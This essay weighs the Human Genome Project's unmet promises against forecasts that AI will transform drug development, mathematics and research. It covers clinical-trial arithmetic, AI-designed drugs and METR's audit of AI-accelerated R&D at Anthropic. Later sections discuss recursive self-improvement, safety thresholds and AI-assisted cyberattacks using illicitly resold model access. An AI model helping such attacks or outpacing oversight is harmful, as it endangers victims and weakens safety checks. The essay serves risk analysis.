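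The claim about complexity is also an objection to a favourite argument of the optimists, that drugs should be designed as aeroplanes are, with software and simulation. Vince Hankes, a partner at the firm that led Isomorphic's funding, made this argument to Fortune (2026), saying that nobody would design an aeroplane by hand today. Engineers can simulate an aeroplane because they have good equations for how air flows and metal bends. Transformer, an AI news publication, made the same point in 2026 about weather forecasting, which also relies on known equations, and noted that biologists can't even list everything the body contains. AlphaFold succeeded without such equations by learning from a large, clean collection of protein structures that scientists had built up over decades, but no comparable collection exists for cancer.

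Missing data can be hard to notice. Chemistry World describes newly discovered "silencers", stretches of DNA that turn genes down and seem to help determine a cell's type. Biologists had overlooked them because they lie in tightly packed DNA that seemed inaccessible and therefore irrelevant. A model trained on the earlier measurements would probably have missed them too. But this is more an argument for better experiments than against AI, since a model could learn from the silencers once biologists had found them.

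Jory Bell, who invests in companies that combine AI and biology, told Transformer that firms that take billions to cure all disease and then fail could be "poisoning the well" for everyone else. Evans feared a similar backlash against genomics in 2011, but funding survived the disappointment and sequencing kept getting cheaper. That is mildly reassuring for AI researchers, but discouraging for anyone who hopes that broken promises will lead people to make more modest ones.

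Of the four, the claim that tools do not equal outcomes has the best support from the genome project's history, because the sequencing clearly succeeded and treatments were still delayed. A sceptic can make this claim without showing that anyone was greedy or dishonest. It also leads to the most definite advice, which is to ask what has to happen between the working tool and the healthier patient, and how long each step usually takes.

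### Biologists who expect more from AI

The same history can support optimism. In May 2026 the host of a KQED radio programme asked Fyodor Urnov, the gene-editing scientist, whether people had overestimated the first draft of the genome. Urnov compared the draft to an ancient map, crude beside Google Maps but good enough to show people where to look. He said that at the pace of his student days, reading the six billion letters in a person's two sets of chromosomes would have taken him about a million years. If someone had told him then that it would take 48 hours in 2026, he said, he would have thought it was a joke.

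Urnov's story was about sequencing, but an optimist could easily apply it to AI. If experts in the 1990s couldn't imagine how fast their own tools would improve, today's experts may be making the same mistake. This argument works well for tools, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' main point, because the million-fold improvement in sequencing didn't bring anything close to that improvement in medicine.

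Manolis Kellis, a computational biologist at MIT, told Cure that adding AI to genomics puts medicine at the threshold of three "paradigm shifts", the first of which is that scientists now gather massive data and form hypotheses afterward. Sydney Brenner complained in 2010 that this habit had corrupted biologists. The history of research on common diseases largely supports Kellis on this point, because genome-wide studies held up far better than earlier guesses about which genes mattered.

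Benjamin Solomon, of the US genome institute, is optimistic for different reasons. In *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine* (2026), he wrote that AI "will cause enormous societal changes, including in biomedicine". He based this mainly on the state of American health care rather than on proteins or variants. He described the system as fragmented, expensive, full of errors and short of clinicians, and therefore ripe for disruption. If he is right, AI could help many patients without curing any disease, by catching mistakes or doing work for which no doctor is available. The genome project's delays are a poor guide to this benefit, because much of it wouldn't depend on a new drug passing trials.

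AI companies prefer other precedents. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) opens with the year 1900, when infectious disease caused about a third of American deaths, and the great improvement that followed. This is fair evidence that science has transformed medicine before, but the transformation was slow. Lander, defending the genome project, pointed out that 60 years passed between the germ theory of disease and lifesaving antibiotics.

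Some people who build biotechnology companies share both the skepticism and the optimism about AI. "Will AI cure cancer? No," Eric Kelsic, the head of the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer. He then asked himself whether AI would be a critical part of how people cure all disease and answered, "Absolutely yes," but gave no date.

### How widespread the argument is

Few published pieces make the comparison explicitly. Lorentzen and Jensen, one a biologist and the other an anthropologist, made it at length. Reid, a genomics executive, made it by citing Clinton's speech and the longer series of promised cures. Journalists wrote most of the earlier versions. These pieces show that informed people take the argument seriously, but not how many biologists believe it. Solomon and Kellis are experts who know the history just as well, and they are enthusiastic about AI.

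Biologists may make this argument more often in conversation than in print, since it is easier to answer a bold AI forecast with "remember the genome project" than to write an essay about it. But people remember striking remarks and forget the colleagues who said nothing, so a few such conversations are poor evidence of what most biologists think. Only a representative survey of biologists could settle that question.

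These published comparisons are also about medicine. Lorentzen and Jensen were predicting the future of drug design, and Reid was responding to a promise to cure disease. Doubts about when AI will match human abilities in general, or about whether it could cause a catastrophe, need further reasons, because neither outcome depends on clinical trials. It is unclear how many biologists extend the comparison that far.

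Salzberg came closer to a general judgement about AI, but he didn't cite the genome project. He mocked a paper in *Nature* about the "AI Scientist", a system that does its own research in machine learning. Its makers had submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70 percent of submissions, and one got in. At that rate, about two of three average papers would have been accepted, so he was right that it was odd to call this a milestone. But the test covered only one early system, so it is weak evidence about what later ones can do.

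## What the genome record says about AI in medicine

Hassabis gave only a sentence or two on ending disease, which leaves little to test. Dario Amodei made a similar forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and explained his reasoning. Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before AI, and he runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He predicted that AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

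### A century of biology in ten years

The 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment and people, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

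He then listed what the compressed century might bring. Cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, doctors could prevent Alzheimer's and cure most genetic diseases, and the human lifespan could double to 150. Collins and Jegalian, who were also optimistic, had expected a lifespan of 90 to 95 years by 2050.

Amodei's main argument is that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing or the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks enough brilliant researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. His evidence is that a few people make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, and that many could have been made years earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial DNA behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.

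The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, because part of the 25 years was spent waiting for data, which more brilliant people couldn't have avoided. In 2005, researchers matched the sequences against databases and worked out that bacteria use this DNA to recognise viruses. Those databases barely existed in the 1980s.

Amodei acknowledges such limits and names five: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Because cells take time to grow and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next, he was "very skeptical" that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year.

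Collins also attached conditions to his forecasts in the Shattuck Lecture, but these mostly concerned laws, doctors' training and the time new therapies would need. The biggest surprises came from the biology. He said humans have "80,000 or so" genes, about four times the true number, and he based his patient John's test results on a few genes with large effects.

Amodei's list of limits is much closer to what delayed genomic medicine. That's a point in his favour, though a forecaster can name every obstacle and still underestimate them. Collins knew that the genetics of common diseases would be hard to untangle, but he still gave John a precise risk for each of five such diseases.

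Amodei's forecast will also be harder to check than Collins's. Collins named calendar years, but Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, so people who disagree about when it arrived will disagree about when they end. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people may not know within that period whether the human lifespan has doubled.

He wrote that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and that this puts humanity on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate after 100 years would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent, of today's, a fall of 87 percent. A fall of 95 percent would take about 148 years. Much of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, and that reduction can't be repeated.

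### From an idea to a patient

A company developing a new drug first chooses a target, usually a protein it thinks drives the disease. It designs a molecule that acts on the target, tests the molecule in animals, runs three phases of human trials and applies for approval. Then doctors have to prescribe the drug.

The table gives typical figures for each step. The success rates for the trials and the review cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The trial lengths are medians from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018). The last column is a judgement about what would remove most of the delay or failure.

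| Step | Typical length | Share that succeed | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 4 to 5 years | Not known | Data for the target, intelligence for the molecule |
| Animal tests | 1 to 2 years | Not known | Tests that better predict what happens in people |
| Phase 1 | 1.6 years | 47% | Intelligence, through better molecules |
| Phase 2 | 2.9 years | 28% | Data, through better targets |
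| Phase 3 | 3.8 years | 55% | Mostly time |
| Regulators' review | About a year | 92% | Faster procedures |
| Adoption by doctors | Up to 10 years | 49% | Money, and proof that the drug is worth it |

Multiplying the four rates from Phase 1 to approval gives an overall success rate of 6.7 percent, the lowest that Norstella has recorded. Wong and colleagues got a higher figure, about 14 percent for 2000 to 2015, partly because they assumed that a drug seen in a late phase had passed the earlier ones.

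The three trial phases add up to about eight years, but companies also spend time between trials. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median for the whole clinical stage at ten years in 2025, up from 8.9 years in 2024 according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. So clinical development got slower in a year when drug companies were enthusiastic about AI.

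Choosing the target is probably the most important step, because a company may not find out for years that it chose badly. Diabetes researchers mistakenly focused on the gene FTO from 2007 until 2014. Cleverer researchers might have doubted it sooner, but they would still have needed measurements from the right cells to find the genes that mattered.

Designing the molecule depends more on intelligence. In 1999 Collins described trials of a drug called sodium phenylbutyrate for cystic fibrosis, which seemed to help more of the faulty protein reach its proper place in the cell. Trikafta, which came 20 years later, does this well. Researchers in 1999 had the right target and roughly the right idea, but they lacked a good enough molecule. A program that could design one might have saved many lives. This case is a better precedent for AI drug design than anything Amodei mentions.

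Animal tests are poor at screening out drugs that will fail in people, since those drugs have usually looked acceptable in animals. *Need for NAMs*, a review of clinical failure rates from 1963 to 2017, calls the record "over half a century of drug development failure" and argues for methods that don't use animals. AI might predict harm to people better than tests on mice do, but only if it is trained on good data about what has harmed people before.

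Some of the time that human trials take is unavoidable. The first boy to develop leukaemia after gene therapy in Paris fell ill more than two years after treatment. A one-year trial would have missed this, however intelligent the people or machines running it.

Amodei is optimistic about the last step, writing that new drugs "generally are successfully deployed and used". *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* suggests otherwise. Of the 190 drugs it followed, all approved between 2004 and 2011, only 49 percent ever ranked among the 3,000 top sellers in their first ten years. Sales are a crude measure, because an excellent drug for a rare disease may sell little. Still, genetic tests that doctors rarely order are a familiar example of a medical advance that works but goes unused.

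### Nine years instead of twelve

Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI made discovery instant but left trials unchanged, the total would fall from twelve years to eight, so faster discovery alone could make the whole process at most 1.5 times as fast. Amodei's forecast requires it to be about ten times as fast.

Better targets could give patients twice as many new drugs, though each would still take nine years. At Norstella's rates, companies need to put about 15 drugs into Phase 1 to get one approval. If better targets doubled the Phase 2 success rate to 56 percent, the overall rate would rise to 13.3 percent, and companies would need only seven or eight drugs per approval.

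A higher success rate can also shorten the wait for the first drug that works, because researchers often need to learn from one failure before they choose the next target. Suppose they try one idea at a time, one idea in ten works, and a failure becomes clear four years into the trials. A failed attempt takes eight years and a successful one takes twelve. On average nine attempts fail first, so the expected wait is 9 × 8 + 12 = 84 years. The table shows how the wait changes.

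| | Discovery takes 4 years | Discovery takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 idea in 10 works | 84 years | 54 years |
| 1 idea in 5 works | 44 years | 29 years |

Real research is faster than this example because companies test many ideas at once. But in the example, doubling the success rate saves 40 years, while cutting discovery to one year saves 30. A program that picked the right targets could therefore be worth more than one that only designed molecules quickly. Doubling the rate is plausible, since drugs with genetic support have been 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

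Amodei doesn't accept that the eight years of trials are fixed. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The arithmetic supports him. To compare two groups of patients, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect needs about this many people in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

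Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who recover without the drug and with it. Each group needs about 1,560 patients if the drug raises recovery from 50 to 55 percent, but only 36 if it raises recovery to 80 percent.

The United States approved the leukaemia drug imatinib less than three years after its first trial began in June 1998, because the results were so dramatic. Amodei cites the COVID vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve. He thinks highly effective drugs could get through the whole process in about a year.

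The vaccines are an unusual case because so many people were catching the virus that researchers could show a benefit within months. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, told Transformer that trials are slow partly because of what they measure. If researchers want to know whether a cancer patient will stay in remission for five years, they have to wait five years, even if a better drug makes the trial more likely to succeed.

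Whether patients see the compressed century depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. At today's median of ten years, a drug that AI designed on its first day would win approval just as Amodei's period ended, leaving no time for a second attempt. If trials took one year, researchers could fit in several rounds. Without much faster trials, Amodei could be right about how quickly scientists will understand disease but wrong about how soon patients will benefit, roughly as the genome project's leaders were.

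### AI-designed drugs in trials

By 2026, companies had tested enough AI-designed drugs to give a first impression of how well they do in trials. One group of researchers looked at 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015 and came from more than 100 AI companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with Phase 1 results succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results.

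*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, offers a sensible explanation for the difference. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and the AI drugs did about as well as others in that phase.

But four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, so AI might be much better than older methods at choosing targets, or worse. The Phase 1 result is also open to dispute because, as *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* notes, most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

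*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer comparison between AI programmes at small drug companies and other programmes at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI programmes passed Phase 1, substantially more than the others. The two groups did not differ in Phase 2, and too few programmes had finished Phase 3 to compare. Roland warns that this sample is small as well.

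If every drug passed Phase 1 at that rate and the later rates stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 percent. That would be worthwhile, but Phase 1 failures cost the least. Most of the AI programmes in the comparison designed molecules for known targets, and a smaller share used AI to find the target.

AI drug companies have had plenty of failures. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy, Exscientia dropped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach didn't work well, and BenevolentAI cut staff after its lead drug disappointed. Since most drugs fail, we can learn little about AI from a few failures, but they do show that designing a drug with AI doesn't guarantee it will work.

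The most advanced success so far is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. In September Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, which it calls the first for a drug developed with generative AI. AI helped to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, as well as to design the molecule.

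*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the discovery stage at about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the drug then went through a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, which mainly tested safety. According to Insilico Medicine, after 12 weeks the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average, while the 17 on placebo had lost about 20 millilitres. This is encouraging because patients with this disease normally get worse, but chance could explain much of the difference between groups this small.

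The Phase 3 trial is conventional, with 320 patients taking either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects to recruit the last patient by November 2028, have results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030, which would be four years after the trial's first dose. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the company, said that AI speeds up the early work, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

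Insilico identified rentosertib's target at the end of 2019. If the company keeps to its schedule, the drug will have taken nearly 11 years, about nine of them after the first human trial began. AI has saved roughly three years, much as in the example of twelve years falling to nine. At the usual success rates for Phase 3 and regulatory review, rentosertib has only about an even chance of approval (0.55 × 0.92 = 0.51).

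A more powerful drug could shorten recruitment, which will take 26 months on this schedule. A trial of a drug with twice the effect would need about a quarter as many patients, and at the same pace the company could recruit them in six or seven months. Approval might then come in early 2029 instead of late 2030, if regulators accepted safety data from so few people. That would be a valuable saving, but the whole process would still take much longer than a year.

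Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's company, is further behind. In January 2025 he hoped to have its drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In 2026 its leading programmes had still not reached trials, so they provide no evidence yet about how well its methods work in patients. When Transformer surveyed the field in 2026, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market.

### What AlphaFold and AlphaGenome predict

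Google DeepMind's two best-known biology models help with different parts of the discovery stage. One of them, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of single proteins, and the version released in 2024 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. A chemist who has chosen a target can use it to design a molecule that binds to it. But AlphaFold doesn't predict whether binding to the target will make a patient better, or whether the drug will damage the liver.

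AlphaGenome, announced in June 2025, addresses a problem that held up genomic medicine for years: how to tell what a variant does when it lies outside the protein-coding parts of genes. It takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts how active the genes in it will be in many types of cell and tissue. Researchers can estimate a variant's effect by changing one letter, running the model again, and comparing the two predictions.

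AlphaGenome's predictions could save a lot of laboratory work. A team with 50 suspicious variants in one region could test the five that the model ranks as most likely to matter. The predictions might also indicate whether the risky version makes a gene more or less active, and therefore whether a drug should block or boost the gene's protein.

FTO would still be a difficult case because its variants affect genes hundreds of thousands of letters away. DeepMind said at the launch that AlphaGenome had trouble with effects over more than 100,000 letters. DeepMind also said it hadn't designed or tested the model for predicting traits from a person's whole genome. AlphaGenome predicts what happens to molecules inside cells, but a disease such as diabetes also depends on organs, diet and years of ageing.

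AlphaGenome can help researchers find the gene a variant affects, and AlphaFold can help them develop a drug that targets a given protein. Neither can show whether the protein is worth targeting in patients, which is the main thing researchers learn in Phase 2 trials.

### One kind of data or a whole workforce

Supporters of AI have a good reply to the comparison with the genome project. The project supplied one kind of data, and people had to do everything else. AI could help with every step, including choosing the target, designing the molecule, planning the trial, finding patients and writing the application. Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that AI will only analyse data.

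If thousands of brilliant virtual geneticists had been available when the draft genome sequence came out in 2001, they could have calculated at once that most candidate-gene studies would produce false results, and told laboratories to stop. They might also have designed cheaper chips. But someone would still have had to collect DNA from thousands of patients with each disease, and later from millions of people. More intelligence might have saved several years of a delay that lasted well over a decade, and it would probably have helped most where people were using a bad method.

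In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty argues that experiments are the main obstacle. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine task in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Making DNA costs about 200 times less than in 2000, but the price hasn't fallen since 2020. Biologists still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in the bacterium *E. coli*, and they don't know what hundreds of its own genes do, even though it is the most studied microbe in the world.

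McCarty also gives an example of why laboratories are hard to automate. The biologist Sam Rodriques spent six months finding out why one of his laboratory's projects kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

McCarty wants biologists to remove these obstacles, for instance by using a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as *E. coli*. He isn't arguing that Amodei's goal is impossible. Amodei could reply that a virtual biologist would make just this sort of improvement. But McCarty sees a circular problem, because AI would speed up the experiments but needs the results of many more experiments before it can predict what cells will do. His list of obstacles is incomplete because it leaves out animal tests and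 clinical trials.

The Transformer essay on cancer describes further obstacles. A biopsy shows a tumour at a single moment, and measuring what is in a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells become resistant to a drug. Much of the old data is in poor condition, some of it in paper notebooks. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a longevity company, said that biology research is still hard for robots because it requires so many small decisions. He added that nobody can measure primate lifespans quickly.

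The essay also describes a possible way to shorten trials. Researchers could measure a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicts survival, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. AI could help find one, but researchers would have to check it against how long real patients lived, and those trials would take as long as trials do now. The biomarker would therefore save little time in the first trials in a new area, though it might save a great deal in later ones.

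Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that he gives no good reason why AI should stay only a bit smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. More intelligent systems might need fewer experiments, or simulate some of them. Amodei answers that extra intelligence helps less and less once other things hold up the work. The history of genomics supports him, at least for questions that nobody can answer without following patients for years.

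Unlike the genome project, AI can work on many steps, which is a good reason to expect shorter delays this time. But this advantage doesn't yet show up in clinical trials, where it would matter most. AI programmes have done no better than others in Phase 2, and the median drug took longer to get through clinical development in 2025 than in 2024. Amodei himself wrote in a 2026 post quoted by Transformer that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises".

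## What the genome record says about rapid AI progress and catastrophic risk

Hassabis and Amodei were forecasting medicine, where the genome project is a close precedent. Sceptics can also turn its history against two broader forecasts. One is that AI will soon transform most kinds of intellectual work. The other is that advanced AI could cause deaths or a loss of human control on a very large scale. The broader argument goes roughly like this:

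1. In 2000 the leaders of a real technical success promised that it would soon transform most people's health.
2. The technology worked, but most of the promised benefits came late or haven't come.
3. So when people who build a technology say it will quickly change the world, their word is worth little.
4. Forecasts of rapid AI progress and AI catastrophe come from people who build AI.
5. AI will also run into the kinds of delay that held up genomic medicine.
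6. Therefore these forecasts probably won't come true soon.

The first two premises are broadly right. The rest of the argument depends on how reliable insiders' forecasts are, who else is making similar forecasts, and whether AI shares the features of genomics that caused the delays.

### The word of people who exaggerate

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will greatly speed up research within a few years, and then people at AI companies tell her that it will. How far she should change her mind depends on how often they would say so if it weren't true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

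odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if it is true ÷ chance of the claim if it is false)

If insiders would make the claim 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.5. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 1:6, or a probability of about 14 percent. If the insiders were careful and would make the claim only 5 percent of the time when it is false, it would raise her probability to 67 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much a habit of exaggeration weakens a claim as evidence.

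An exaggerator's claim still isn't evidence that the opposite is true, so "they said that about the genome too" is only a reason to disregard a promise. If insiders would make the claim whether or not it was true, she should ignore them and stay at 10 percent. Her estimate would fall below that only if they made the claim less often when it was true than when it was false, which would be very odd behaviour.

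Suppose people with nothing to gain measure how fast AI is improving, and their results are five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| What she has heard | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The insiders' claim | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| The insiders' claim and the measurements | 5 to 6 | 45% |
| The measurements only | 5 to 9 | 36% |

Someone who ignored the insiders completely would still reach 36 percent. The genome project is no reason to reduce the factor of five, because Collins's overconfidence about diabetes drugs is not evidence that an outside evaluator scored a test incorrectly.

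The project could still affect her starting estimate. If she thought AI was a lot like genomics, she might start at 2 percent instead of 10, and the same claim and measurements would raise her estimate only to about 13 percent. So how closely AI resembles genomics can matter more than whether the insiders exaggerate.

### Measuring progress inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, came fairly close to making this kind of independent measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and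 October 2025.

The public evidence for this is an index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. If that guess is right and the effects of the different causes simply add up, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

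This evidence is less independent than the measurements in the example. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. A bigger problem is that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers must therefore take METR's word for part of the conclusion. If that lowers the factor from five to two, the person in the example goes from 14 percent to 25 percent instead of 45 percent.

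Anthropic had been more cautious than METR, at least in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

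The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a company that only wanted to impress investors would have rounded up. Anthropic had a reason to round down, because its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The genome project's leaders had much less reason to play down their progress. With AI, readers have to work out whether the incentives favor overstatement or understatement in each claim.

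METR had also objected to weak evidence for a reassuring conclusion. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. Sceptics who discount insiders' promises should also discount their reassurances.

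Several forecasters had expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong. One year of data, with an uncertainty range from 1.5 to 2.8, isn't a good basis for predicting a date.

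The measurements may also become less useful. They mainly cover tasks with clear answers, and the best models now get close to full marks on many of the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. If outsiders can no longer measure progress, they will have to rely more on what insiders tell them, and the genome project's record of exaggeration will matter more.

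### Which delays apply outside medicine

The table gives a rough judgement of how far the delays that held up genomic medicine apply in other fields.

| Field | Missing knowledge | Time to test an idea | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic medicine | Which of thousands of variants matter, and how | About ten years of human trials | Slow |
| Mathematics | Little beyond the problem itself | Often hours, if a computer can check the proof | Needed only for practical uses |
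| Software | What users want, and how old systems behave | Minutes to months | Fast in software companies, slow in hospitals |
| AI research | Which new methods will work | Hours to months of computing | Almost immediate inside the laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Where the weaknesses are | Minutes to days | Fast for attackers, slow for defenders |

Progress in mathematics has sped up sharply. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) listed the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most in their papers and found that 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. djbinder also reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

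Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) estimates that the six months brought 25 years of normal progress, a fiftyfold acceleration. Many people considered Amodei's forecast of a tenfold acceleration in biology wild. The count comes from Damon Binder, who studies AI risk for a living, so he might be inclined to find dramatic progress. But other mathematicians can check whether a listed problem has been solved, so his motives matter less than Collins's did when he forecast a transformation of medicine.

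Mathematics moves quickly partly because failed attempts take little time and money. In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000, a success rate of about 9 percent. By OpenAI's own count, 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions, and most of the others solved special cases. Drugs that enter clinical trials succeed at a similar rate, about 7 percent. But a failed drug can take years and cost many millions of dollars, whereas each of OpenAI's results took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

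It also helps that computers can check proofs. About 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Biologists have no such program for checking a proposed cure. Only 21 percent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which are often easier to check than a general proof.

Some of the most striking testimony came from mathematicians, who have little to gain from praising software that does their job. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and said he had thought one of them was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer wrote "I am stunned" after finding that the model had used one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that relied on it, to solve two almost unrelated problems.

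A sceptic can reply that the genome was also sequenced ahead of schedule. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results. One result is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but he doesn't expect anyone to use the method in practice soon. He has no doubt that the ideas would eventually lead to useful things if mathematicians understood them. The genome project's defenders said much the same in 2010. These mathematical results are strong evidence that forecasts about AI tools should be taken seriously, but much weaker evidence of when other people's lives will change.

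AI research is different because it produces tools that its researchers can use at once. An Anthropic researcher can use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for a ten-year trial. But limited computing power and the need to choose which experiments to run can still hold up the work. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, she can at most double her output until AI also helps with the other half. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

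Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't examine the reasons because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Geneticists could also easily have overlooked a bottleneck in 2001, when nobody knew that diabetes involved hundreds of regions of the genome. But an AI laboratory gets results in weeks, so it would probably discover a similar mistake much sooner than the geneticists did.

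### Attackers don't wait for approval

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers use security-testing software with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These systems work faster than people, search exhaustively, and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

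An attacker can use a tool the day it works, without a regulator's permission, a training course or a hospital budget. Slow adoption matters mostly because it leaves victims exposed. The agency gives the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI system can find in minutes. One of the agency's technical leaders expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

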